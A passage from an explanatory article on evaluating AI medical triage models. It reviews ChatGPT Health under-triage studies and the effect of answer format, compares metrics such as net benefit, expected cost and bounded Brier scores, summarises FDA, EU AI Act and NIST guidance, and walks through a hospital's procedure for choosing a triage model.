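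A reviewer raised this in the study's published peer review file, writing that the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times" if the variations do not affect its output. Comparing variants of the same scenario is still a good way to measure the effect of a variation, just as testing two models on the same cases is a good way to compare them. In scenarios where two answers were acceptable, the share of replies that changed rose from 3% to 13% when the scenario included the remark playing down the symptoms.

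The study also shows that the class with the lowest accuracy is not always the safety-critical one. ChatGPT Health was right in 48% of emergency replies but only 35% of replies about patients who could stay at home. A team that looked only at worst-class accuracy would have concentrated on less urgent cases such as sore throats. The study reported both kinds of error, which avoids the forecaster's dilemma.

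In their responses to reviewers, Ramaswamy and colleagues argued that standard wording let them measure the effect of race or an obstacle to care without interference from differences in writing style. They said a forced choice gave reproducible results without the need to interpret long answers. They accepted that the emergency sample was small, but argued that the failures were clear. In some replies, for example, ChatGPT Health recognised ketoacidosis and still advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. One such failure is enough to justify more testing, even if 64 replies are too few to establish a failure rate.

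They also argued that real users write less clearly, so real performance was unlikely to be better. That is plausible, but the study did not test it.

### Did the answer format cause the failures?

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested whether the forced choice caused the failures. The first version of their paper, from March 2026, used 17 scenarios of their own and five general-purpose models. On an asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency department in 25 attempts when it had to answer with a letter, but recommended it in all 25 attempts when it could answer in its own words. GPT-5.2 recommended it four times with letter answers and 25 times with free answers. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. Across all the scenarios, accuracy was 6.4 points higher with natural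 messages and free answers, and they concluded that natural interaction rescued the models' performance.

They later withdrew that general claim. For the revised paper, they tested six models on the basic version of each of the original study's 60 written cases, and changed the wording and the answer format separately. Two AI judges sorted the free-text answers into the four categories.

| Wording and answer format | Accuracy, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
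|---|---|---|
| Original wording, letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original wording, free answer | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's wording, free answer | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's wording, letter | 84.4% | 21% |

This time free answers scored lower. From the first row to the third, accuracy fell by only three points while under-triage of emergencies tripled, so a team tracking only accuracy would have seen little change.

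The 50% figure overstates how dangerous the free answers were. All those counted as under-triage advised care the same day, and most told the patient to go to the emergency department if a symptom or measurement got worse. The judges had to score these answers as "within 24 to 48 hours". A physician who reviewed two of them considered both safe and doubted that the asthma patient needed an emergency department. Some of the measured failures may therefore reflect disagreement among doctors about the correct answer.

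The follow-up does not overturn the original result either. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health because OpenAI did not offer it in their region. They note that ChatGPT Health under-triaged only one of the four basic emergency cases, or 25%. But it failed on 15 of the 16 variants of the asthma case without objective data, and the one it got right was the basic version, so the 25% probably understates the problem. Their own percentages cover six models but only the same two emergency scenarios.

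They propose a test in which the model can ask questions and receive scripted answers before it gives advice. That would be closer to how people use a chatbot, and testers could still give every model the same information. Estimating an under-triage rate to within 10 points would require about 100 different emergencies.

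## Which metric should decide a deployment?

Once a test includes enough emergencies, a buyer can count how many each model catches and how many false alarms it raises. To choose between models using those counts, the buyer has to judge how harmful a missed emergency is compared with a false alarm. It is easiest to make that judgement, and pick a metric that reflects it, before anyone has seen the scores.

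### From harms to a threshold

*Decision curve analysis revisited* derives a decision threshold from two quantities. Treating a patient who has the disease brings a benefit *P*, and treating one who does not causes a loss *L*. For a patient whose probability of disease is *p*, treatment is worthwhile when *pP* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which happens when *p* exceeds

*t* = *L*/(*L* + *P*).

So *t* is the lowest risk at which one would act. In the telephone triage example, the harm of a false alarm is set to 1 and the harm of a missed emergency to *c*, which gives *t* = 1/(1 + *c*). A hospital that considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm should send a caller to a nurse whenever the risk of an emergency is above 10%.

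*Net benefit* uses the same threshold to score a model:

net benefit = TP/*N* − FP/*N* × *t*/(1 − *t*),

where *N* is the number of cases. The last factor equals *L*/*P*, so it converts false alarms into the same unit as emergencies caught. The formula descends from the one Peirce proposed for tornado forecasts in 1884. As *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* explains, net benefit is Peirce's average profit per prediction divided by the profit from one true positive.

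The table gives net benefit per 10,000 calls for models A and B. At a threshold of 10%, B's net benefit is 46, equivalent to catching 46 emergencies with no false alarms.

| Risk at which one would act (*t*) | False alarms accepted per emergency caught | Model A | Model B | Flag no calls | Flag every call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 48 | 86 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 19 | 40 | 69 | 0 | −421 |
| 10% | 9 | 28 | 46 | 0 | −1,000 |
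| 16.8% | 4.95 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −1,900 |
| 25% | 3 | −16 | −42 | 0 | −3,200 |

B beats A when *t* is below about 17%, which is equivalent to the break-even cost ratio of 4.95, since 1/(1 + 4.95) = 16.8%. A is the best choice when *t* is between about 17% and 20%, and above about 20% the hospital does better with neither model. Flagging every call beats B only if *t* is below about 0.1%, meaning the hospital would accept about 950 false alarms to catch one more emergency.

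*Expected cost* adds up the harm of the errors instead. It equals (FP + *c* × FN)/*N* per call. Net benefit equals the prevalence minus (expected cost per call)/*c*, so the two measures always rank a set of yes-or-no decisions in the same order.

### Decision curves

Vickers and Elkin introduced decision curve analysis in 2006. According to *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, they wanted a method that would show whether a model is worth using, which AUROC and calibration do not, and that would take less work than a full decision analysis. A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold *t* over the range that sensible people might choose. The plot also includes a curve for treating every patient and a flat line at zero for treating none. A model is worth considering only where its curve is above both.

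Models A and B give fixed yes-or-no answers, so their counts stay the same in every row of the table. For a model that produces probabilities, *t* both weights the false positives and determines which patients count as positive, so the counts change along the curve.

At a 10% threshold, the ovarian tumour model ADNEX has a net benefit of 0.443 per woman, compared with 0.428 for giving everyone advanced surgery. ADNEX spares 296 women with benign tumours from that surgery but misses 20 cancers. At this threshold, one missed cancer is weighted the same as nine unnecessary operations, so the 20 misses offset 180 of the operations avoided and leave a net gain of 116. That is equivalent to avoiding 13 unnecessary operations per 100 women without missing any additional cancers.

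At a threshold of 5%, each missed cancer would cancel out the benefit of sparing 19 women surgery. ADNEX would do worse than operating on everyone if it still missed 20 cancers, but it would miss fewer, because surgeons would also operate on women whose estimated risk is between 5% and 10%. Van Calster and colleagues found that ADNEX had a higher net benefit than operating on everyone or on no one at every threshold from 5% to 40%.

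Decision curves also reveal bad probabilities. *Decision curve analysis*, a paper on confidence intervals for net benefit, cites a comparison of two models that predict prostate cancer on biopsy. The Sunnybrook model had the higher AUROC, 0.67 against 0.61, but some of its probabilities were inaccurate. A doctor could not tell from those two facts which model would lead to better decisions, because no rule converts miscalibration into points of AUROC. Net benefit combines both into one figure.

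Two teams that agree about the harms can still choose different thresholds if one calculates expected cost and the other calculates net benefit. The team using net benefit keeps the threshold at *t*, while the team using expected cost usually picks whichever threshold gives the lowest cost. If a missed cancer is nine times as bad as unnecessary surgery, *t* is 10%, but ADNEX's expected cost was lowest at 6% (0.35 per woman, compared with 0.38 at 10%). Van Calster and colleagues found 23% more cancers in this group than ADNEX had predicted, so a woman with an estimated risk of 6% was probably at higher risk than that. A hospital can either correct the probabilities or lower its threshold, in which case it should check the new threshold on other patients.

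### What if people disagree about the harms?

The obvious objection is that nobody knows *t*. *Decision curve analysis revisited* says the ratio of loss to profit is typically subjective and can be expected to vary between clinicians and between patients. The paper on breast irradiation says profit and loss are impossible to measure in most applications.

A buyer can decide without an exact figure, however. To choose between A and B, the hospital only has to decide whether a missed emergency is more or less than five times as bad as a false alarm. People who disagree about whether the ratio is 20 or 50 can still agree that it is above five.

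It is often easy to find a plausible range of thresholds by ruling out values that are clearly too low or too high. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* evaluated thresholds from 5% to 20% for bleeding after tonsil removal, which affects 0.8% to 3.5% of patients. Those thresholds are above the usual bleeding rate but below the point where it would be unreasonable to do nothing. If one model has the highest curve across such a range, people who disagree about how harmful each kind of error is would still choose the same model. If the curves cross inside the range, they need to settle whether the threshold should be above or below the crossing.

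A team that doesn't state a ratio still uses one implicitly. Picking the model with the highest accuracy sets *t* to 50%. Using F1 makes *t* depend on the model's quality, and using balanced accuracy makes it depend on the prevalence.

### Four rules applied to the same models

Minimising expected cost is only one possible rule. A buyer could instead require a minimum recall on emergencies and then choose the most accurate model that meets it, or choose the model with the best result on its worst group. A buyer could also compare models only by their average harm over the worst 1% of calls, which risk managers call *conditional value at risk*.

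The table shows all four metrics for models A, B and C and for the policy of flagging every call. The two groups are routine calls and emergencies. Model C catches 50 emergencies, the same number as A, but raises only 50 false alarms.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Flag every call | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost, miss = 10 false alarms | 698 | 496 | 550 | 9,900 | B |
| Total cost, miss = 5 false alarms | 448 | 446 | 300 | 9,900 | C |
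| Accuracy, if recall is at least 80% | Excluded | 95.9% | Excluded | 1.0% | B |
| Accuracy on the worst group | 50% | 90% | 50% | 0% | B |
| Average loss on the worst 1% of calls, miss = 10 | 5.5 | 1.9 | 5.5 | 1.0 | Flag every call |

B is better than A in every row, although the margin is tiny at a ratio of 5. The rules require different information and fail in different ways.

Calculating expected cost requires a cost ratio and, if the test contains extra emergencies, the prevalence of emergencies in actual use. Apart from disputes over the ratio, the main weakness of expected cost is that it ignores who bears the harm. The total is the same whether Model B's ten misses are spread across all kinds of caller or all involve people who speak through an interpreter.

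A regulator can easily check a minimum recall, but setting one doesn't remove the need to weigh missed emergencies against false alarms. Van Calster and colleagues object that a rule such as "at least 90% sensitivity" only sounds reasonable, because the threshold needed to meet it depends on the prevalence and on how many false positives the model raises. Model B has 90% recall and a 4% false-positive rate. When emergencies are 1% of calls, it raises 4.4 false alarms for each emergency it catches. When they are 0.1%, it raises 44, yet it still meets the rule.

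A recall floor also puts no limit on how many false alarms the buyer accepts to reach it. Suppose the floor is 91% and a model D catches 92 emergencies while raising 3,000 false alarms. Under the rule, the hospital rejects B and chooses D, which catches two more emergencies but raises 2,604 more false alarms, or 1,302 for each extra emergency caught. Above the floor, however, extra recall counts only through accuracy, where catching one more emergency counts for no more than avoiding one false alarm.

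Chance also affects whether a model meets a minimum recall. A model whose true recall is exactly 90% will score below 90% on a sample of 100 emergencies about 42% of the time. A buyer can require the lower end of the confidence interval to meet that minimum, but then good models will fail unless the sample is large.

The worst-group rule requires a list of groups, but no estimate of how harmful each error is. It protects the interpreter's callers if they are on the list. But the lowest of several noisy scores is a poor estimate of the lowest true score. For example, in a test with ten groups of 50 cases, suppose model P's true accuracy is 90% on every group, while model Q's is 95% on nine groups and 84% on the tenth. P is better by this rule. Yet on average P's lowest observed score would be 83.1% and Q's would be 83.6%, because any of P's ten groups could score low by chance, while Q's lowest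 score usually comes from its tenth group.

Critics also worry that improving the worst-group result may make results worse for other people. Suppose model E is right on 91% of emergencies and 91% of routine calls. Its worst-group accuracy is one point higher than B's, so it ranks higher under the rule, although it catches just one more emergency and raises 495 more false alarms. Yang and colleagues saw signs of this trade-off on real datasets.

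Making one group worse without helping another is called *levelling down*. The worst-group rule neither rewards nor penalises it, because lowering B's accuracy on routine calls from 96% to 90% would leave its worst result at 90%. A rule that minimises the gap between groups is worse, because it would count that change as an improvement. A buyer can guard against both problems by using the average to break ties and by rejecting any model that is more than a set amount worse than the current one on any group.

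The tail rule requires a severity for every error and a choice of tail size. It is attractive when one catastrophic error matters more than many small ones. In the table, though, it selects the absurd policy of flagging every call. The worst 100 calls under that policy are all false alarms with a loss of 1 each, and the other 9,800 false alarms don't affect the score because they fall outside the tail.

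The size of the tail also changes the break-even between A and B. With a 1% tail, B wins if a miss is at all worse than a false alarm. With a 3% tail, B wins if a miss is more than 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. Once the tail exceeds about 4.1% of calls, it includes every error that either model makes, and the break-even returns to 4.95. It is therefore safer to use a tail measure alongside expected cost than in place of it.

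For most deployments, expected cost is the best metric to use because it makes the weight given to each kind of error explicit, so people can challenge it. A minimum recall or a limit for the worst-performing group works well as a second condition, to catch cases where a low total cost hides a group that gets almost no benefit.

### Where published guidance disagrees

*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (Van Calster and colleagues, *The Lancet Digital Health*, December 2025) offers guidance based on two tests of 32 measures. The first is whether the correct probabilities get the best expected score, which is the idea behind proper scoring rules. The second is whether a measure captures either statistical performance alone or the value of decisions, with the consequences of errors properly weighed. Seventeen measures pass both tests, 14 pass one,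 and F1 passes neither.

When Van Calster and colleagues corrected ADNEX's probabilities for the new group of patients, every strictly proper score improved. But nearly all the summary measures of classification at the 10% threshold, which include accuracy and F1, got markedly worse. A team that selected models by those measures would have kept the version with the wrong probabilities.

They recommend that every report include AUROC, a calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the disease. They also state that no AUROC is high enough to call a model useful.

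Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, start from the decision and ask two things about it. Can the user decide each case separately, or is there room for only a fixed number, such as the beds in an intensive-care unit? And does the user know the cost ratio when choosing the model? Their answers lead to different metrics:

| | Each case decided separately | Only *K* cases can be flagged |
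|---|---|---|
| Cost ratio or *K* known | Net benefit | Precision or recall among the *K* cases |
| Cost ratio or *K* uncertain | Brier score or log loss | AUROC or AUPRC |

Accuracy belongs in the top left cell because it is equivalent to net benefit when both kinds of error are weighted equally. Flores and colleagues think most real decisions belong in the bottom left. But when they used a language model to classify the metrics in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, they found that more than half of the papers at two of the conferences used accuracy, and fewer than 15% used proper scoring rules.

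AUROC is the clearest point of disagreement. Van Calster and colleagues include it in their core set to measure ranking, and add net benefit to account for harm. Flores and colleagues would reserve it for cases where places are limited. They cite the statistician David Hand's argument that, when each case is decided separately, AUROC weights the possible cost ratios by how often the model produces each score, so two models get different weights for the same errors. Both groups would reject a choice made on AUROC alone.

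They also handle uncertain costs differently. Van Calster and colleagues draw the curve and let readers look at the relevant part. Flores and colleagues want a single number, but one that covers only plausible thresholds. The ordinary Brier score averages over all thresholds from 0 to 100%, including many that no doctor would use. Their *bounded* version works as follows:

1. Choose the lowest and highest plausible thresholds, such as 1.66% and 3%.
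2. Move every predicted risk outside that range to the nearest end. A prediction of 40% becomes 3%, since a doctor would treat the patient either way.
3. Calculate the Brier score of the new predictions.
4. Subtract the score that perfect predictions would get after the same adjustment.

The result is proportional to the average harm across the range. Flores and colleagues tested the metric on models that predict breast cancer, where different guidelines recommend the preventive drug tamoxifen above a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%.

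| Model | AUROC | Brier score | Bounded Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.601 | 0.0263 | 0.000662 |
| Logistic regression with breast density | 0.606 | 0.0263 | 0.000662 |
| XGBoost | 0.574 | 0.0263 | 0.000662 |
| XGBoost, trained for a 2% threshold | 0.591 | 0.0415 | 0.000545 |

Lower Brier scores are better. The last model is by far the worst over all thresholds but the best over the ones that doctors use, where its score is 18% lower than the others'. This reversal is between two ranges of thresholds applied to the same patients, so a search for subgroups of patients on which the model does poorly would not have found it. Moderate changes to the ends of the range did not change the ordering.

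An average over a bounded range can still hide a disagreement within that range. Suppose the hospital's plausible thresholds ran from 5% to 40%, as they did for ADNEX. The table gives the average harm per 10,000 calls, with a false alarm weighted by *t* and a miss by 1 − *t*.

| | Model A | Model B | Flag no calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for every threshold (bounded Brier score) | 83 | 97 | 78 |
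| Equal weight on a log-odds scale (bounded log loss) | 77 | 80 | 82 |
| Threshold of 10% only | 65 | 49 | 90 |

A different option scores best in each row. The bounded log loss gives more weight than the bounded Brier score to low thresholds, where misses matter most. Neither weighting is wrong, but the hospital's choice of scale would determine which model it deploys. The hospital should look at the curve first and use an average only if one model leads across most of the range or if the hospital can justify the weights.

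*Metrics reloaded* (2022), a framework for medical image analysis, covers tasks that the other two leave out. Users first list the relevant properties of their problem in a "problem fingerprint". The framework then assigns the problem to one of four types and recommends metrics for it. The types are classifying a whole image, labelling each pixel, detecting objects, and detecting and outlining each object.

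The type of task explains part of the argument over F1. Software that marks suspicious spots on a scan has no definite number of true negatives, because nobody can count the places where it correctly marked nothing. So accuracy and the false-positive rate are undefined, but precision and recall can still be calculated. Van Calster and colleagues explicitly exclude such tasks from their criticism. A radiology department may therefore need one metric for finding spots and another for deciding which patients to call back, even if it uses the same software for both.

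### What official texts require

None of the main official texts tells a developer which metric should decide a deployment, and most are drafts or not yet in force.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices on 6 January 2025. The draft takes a "total product lifecycle" approach, covering a device from design to use, as Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*. In early 2026, the final version was still on the FDA's B-list of planned guidance. According to *AI as health care*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the agency encourages and increasingly expects developers to validate performance across representative populations, address bias early and monitor devices after release.

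Validation on a representative population can still overlook a safety-critical group of cases. A chest X-ray model validated this way could have excellent results for both sexes and all ages but miss collapsed lungs in patients without chest drains.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Developers choose the accuracy metrics and must declare them, along with the accuracy levels, in the instructions for use. The European Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The developers' duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product laws in Annex I.

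The Act's explanatory text adds that developers should present this information clearly and without misleading statements (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 74*). Annex IV requires the technical documentation to describe the accuracy metrics, and appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* refers developers to an international specification, ISO/IEC TS 4213, for an overview of classification measures. The documentation must also give the degree of accuracy for specific groups of people, which covers slices such as older patients but not slices defined by the situation, such as night-time driving. A developer could truthfully declare model A's 97.5% accuracy, but a hospital could not tell from that figure that the model missed 50 emergencies.

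In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, a draft set of practices for evaluating language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as voluntary and preliminary. They cover setting objectives, choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft suggests that testers consider reporting results for individual questions as well as totals, and notes that high-stakes assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behaviour.

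Results for individual questions are the more valuable of these, because a buyer who has them can calculate the score on any slice.

The Princeton researchers asked NIST to go further and have reports include the worst outcomes and the distribution of severity, because an answer in the wrong format and a deleted database count equally in an average. They also recommend running each task several times, since a single run can't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. They used five runs in their own tests of 14 models. Suppose two AI agents each succeed 70% of the time. One always fails on the same 30% of tasks, so its users can avoid giving it those tasks. The other fails on different tasks in each run, so its users can't know which tasks to avoid.

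Other official documents do not settle which metric should decide a deployment. Guidance published in July by NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover the interpretation of results or adversarial testing of safeguards. A second NIST report, AI 800-3, proposes statistical models that often give more precise estimates of uncertainty, and illustrates them with 22 language models on three benchmarks. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from August, is closer to what a buyer needs. It sets out a four-stage method for building a test around an organisation's own objectives. The organisation still has to decide what those objectives are and how much each harm matters.

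### A worked procedure

The steps below apply this to a hospital that is choosing a telephone triage model.

The hospital should first name the decision the model makes and the harms its errors can cause. The model decides whether a caller speaks to a nurse now or receives written advice. A false alarm takes up a nurse's time, and a missed emergency can kill someone. The hospital should involve patients in weighing these harms.

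The hospital should also ask whether it can decide each call separately. Model A flags 248 calls in 10,000 and model B flags 486. If the nurses can take only 300, the right-hand column of the table by Flores and colleagues applies, and the hospital should compare how many emergencies each model catches among its 300 highest-ranked calls.

**2. The hospital sets the slices and error weights before testing.** It writes down that a missed emergency is 9 to 19 times as bad as a false alarm, so *t* is between 5% and 10%. It defines an emergency by what the caller turned out to have, and names two smaller slices, callers with an interpreter and callers who describe chest pain vaguely. As a second condition, it requires recall of at least 80% on emergencies. Van Calster and colleagues recommend publishing such protocols beforehand to prevent "performance hacking", in which researchers try measures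 until one looks good.

**3. The hospital sets each model's operating point.** If the models produce probabilities, it checks their calibration on its own past calls and chooses a threshold for each model. It uses different calls for the final test.

**4. Test all the models on the same calls and report each slice with an interval.** The results should include the raw counts:

| | Model A | Model B |
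|---|---|---|
| Emergencies caught | 50 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| 95% interval for recall | 40% to 60% | 83% to 94% |
| False alarms | 198 of 9,900 | 396 of 9,900 |
| Net benefit per 10,000 calls, *t* = 5% | 40 | 69 |
| Net benefit per 10,000 calls, *t* = 10% | 28 | 46 |

**5. Apply the rule.** B has the higher net benefit at both ends of the range, and it passes the 80% condition even at the low end of its interval. A fails that condition. The hospital should also check whether chance could change the result. If the two models' misses are unrelated, B's true lead is probably between 29 and 51 emergencies per 100. With a lead of 29, B raises 198/29 = 6.8 extra false alarms for each extra emergency it catches, which is still below the nine the hospital is willing to accept.

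Model C is a closer competitor, since B raises 8.65 more false alarms than C for each extra emergency it catches. The choice is clear at a ratio of 19, but at nine a slightly different sample could reverse it. The hospital could test the models on more emergencies or ask its staff and patients whether nine is the right lower limit. If the smaller slices contain only a handful of calls, it should report them as counts and not base the decision on them.

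**6. Monitoring the slice after release.** False alarms are easy to count because a nurse speaks to every caller the model flags, but misses are much harder to find. B leaves 9,514 of every 10,000 calls unflagged, and ten of those are emergencies, so a nurse who reviewed 1,000 unflagged calls at random would find about one emergency. The hospital will learn more by checking which unflagged callers reached an emergency department within a few days, although this will miss callers who went elsewhere or died at home.

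At 10,000 calls a month, a fall in recall from 90% to 80% would raise misses from about 10 to about 20. One bad month could be chance, but two or three in a row would justify an investigation. The hospital should decide in advance how many misses would lead it to change the threshold or switch the model off.

A hospital should also repeat the slice test before it installs any update, because the old threshold may no longer suit the updated model, as happened with the guardrail probes. For medical devices in the United States, the FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers how a manufacturer can describe planned changes to an AI model in advance. The hospital can ask whether that plan includes a test on emergencies and what result would stop the update.
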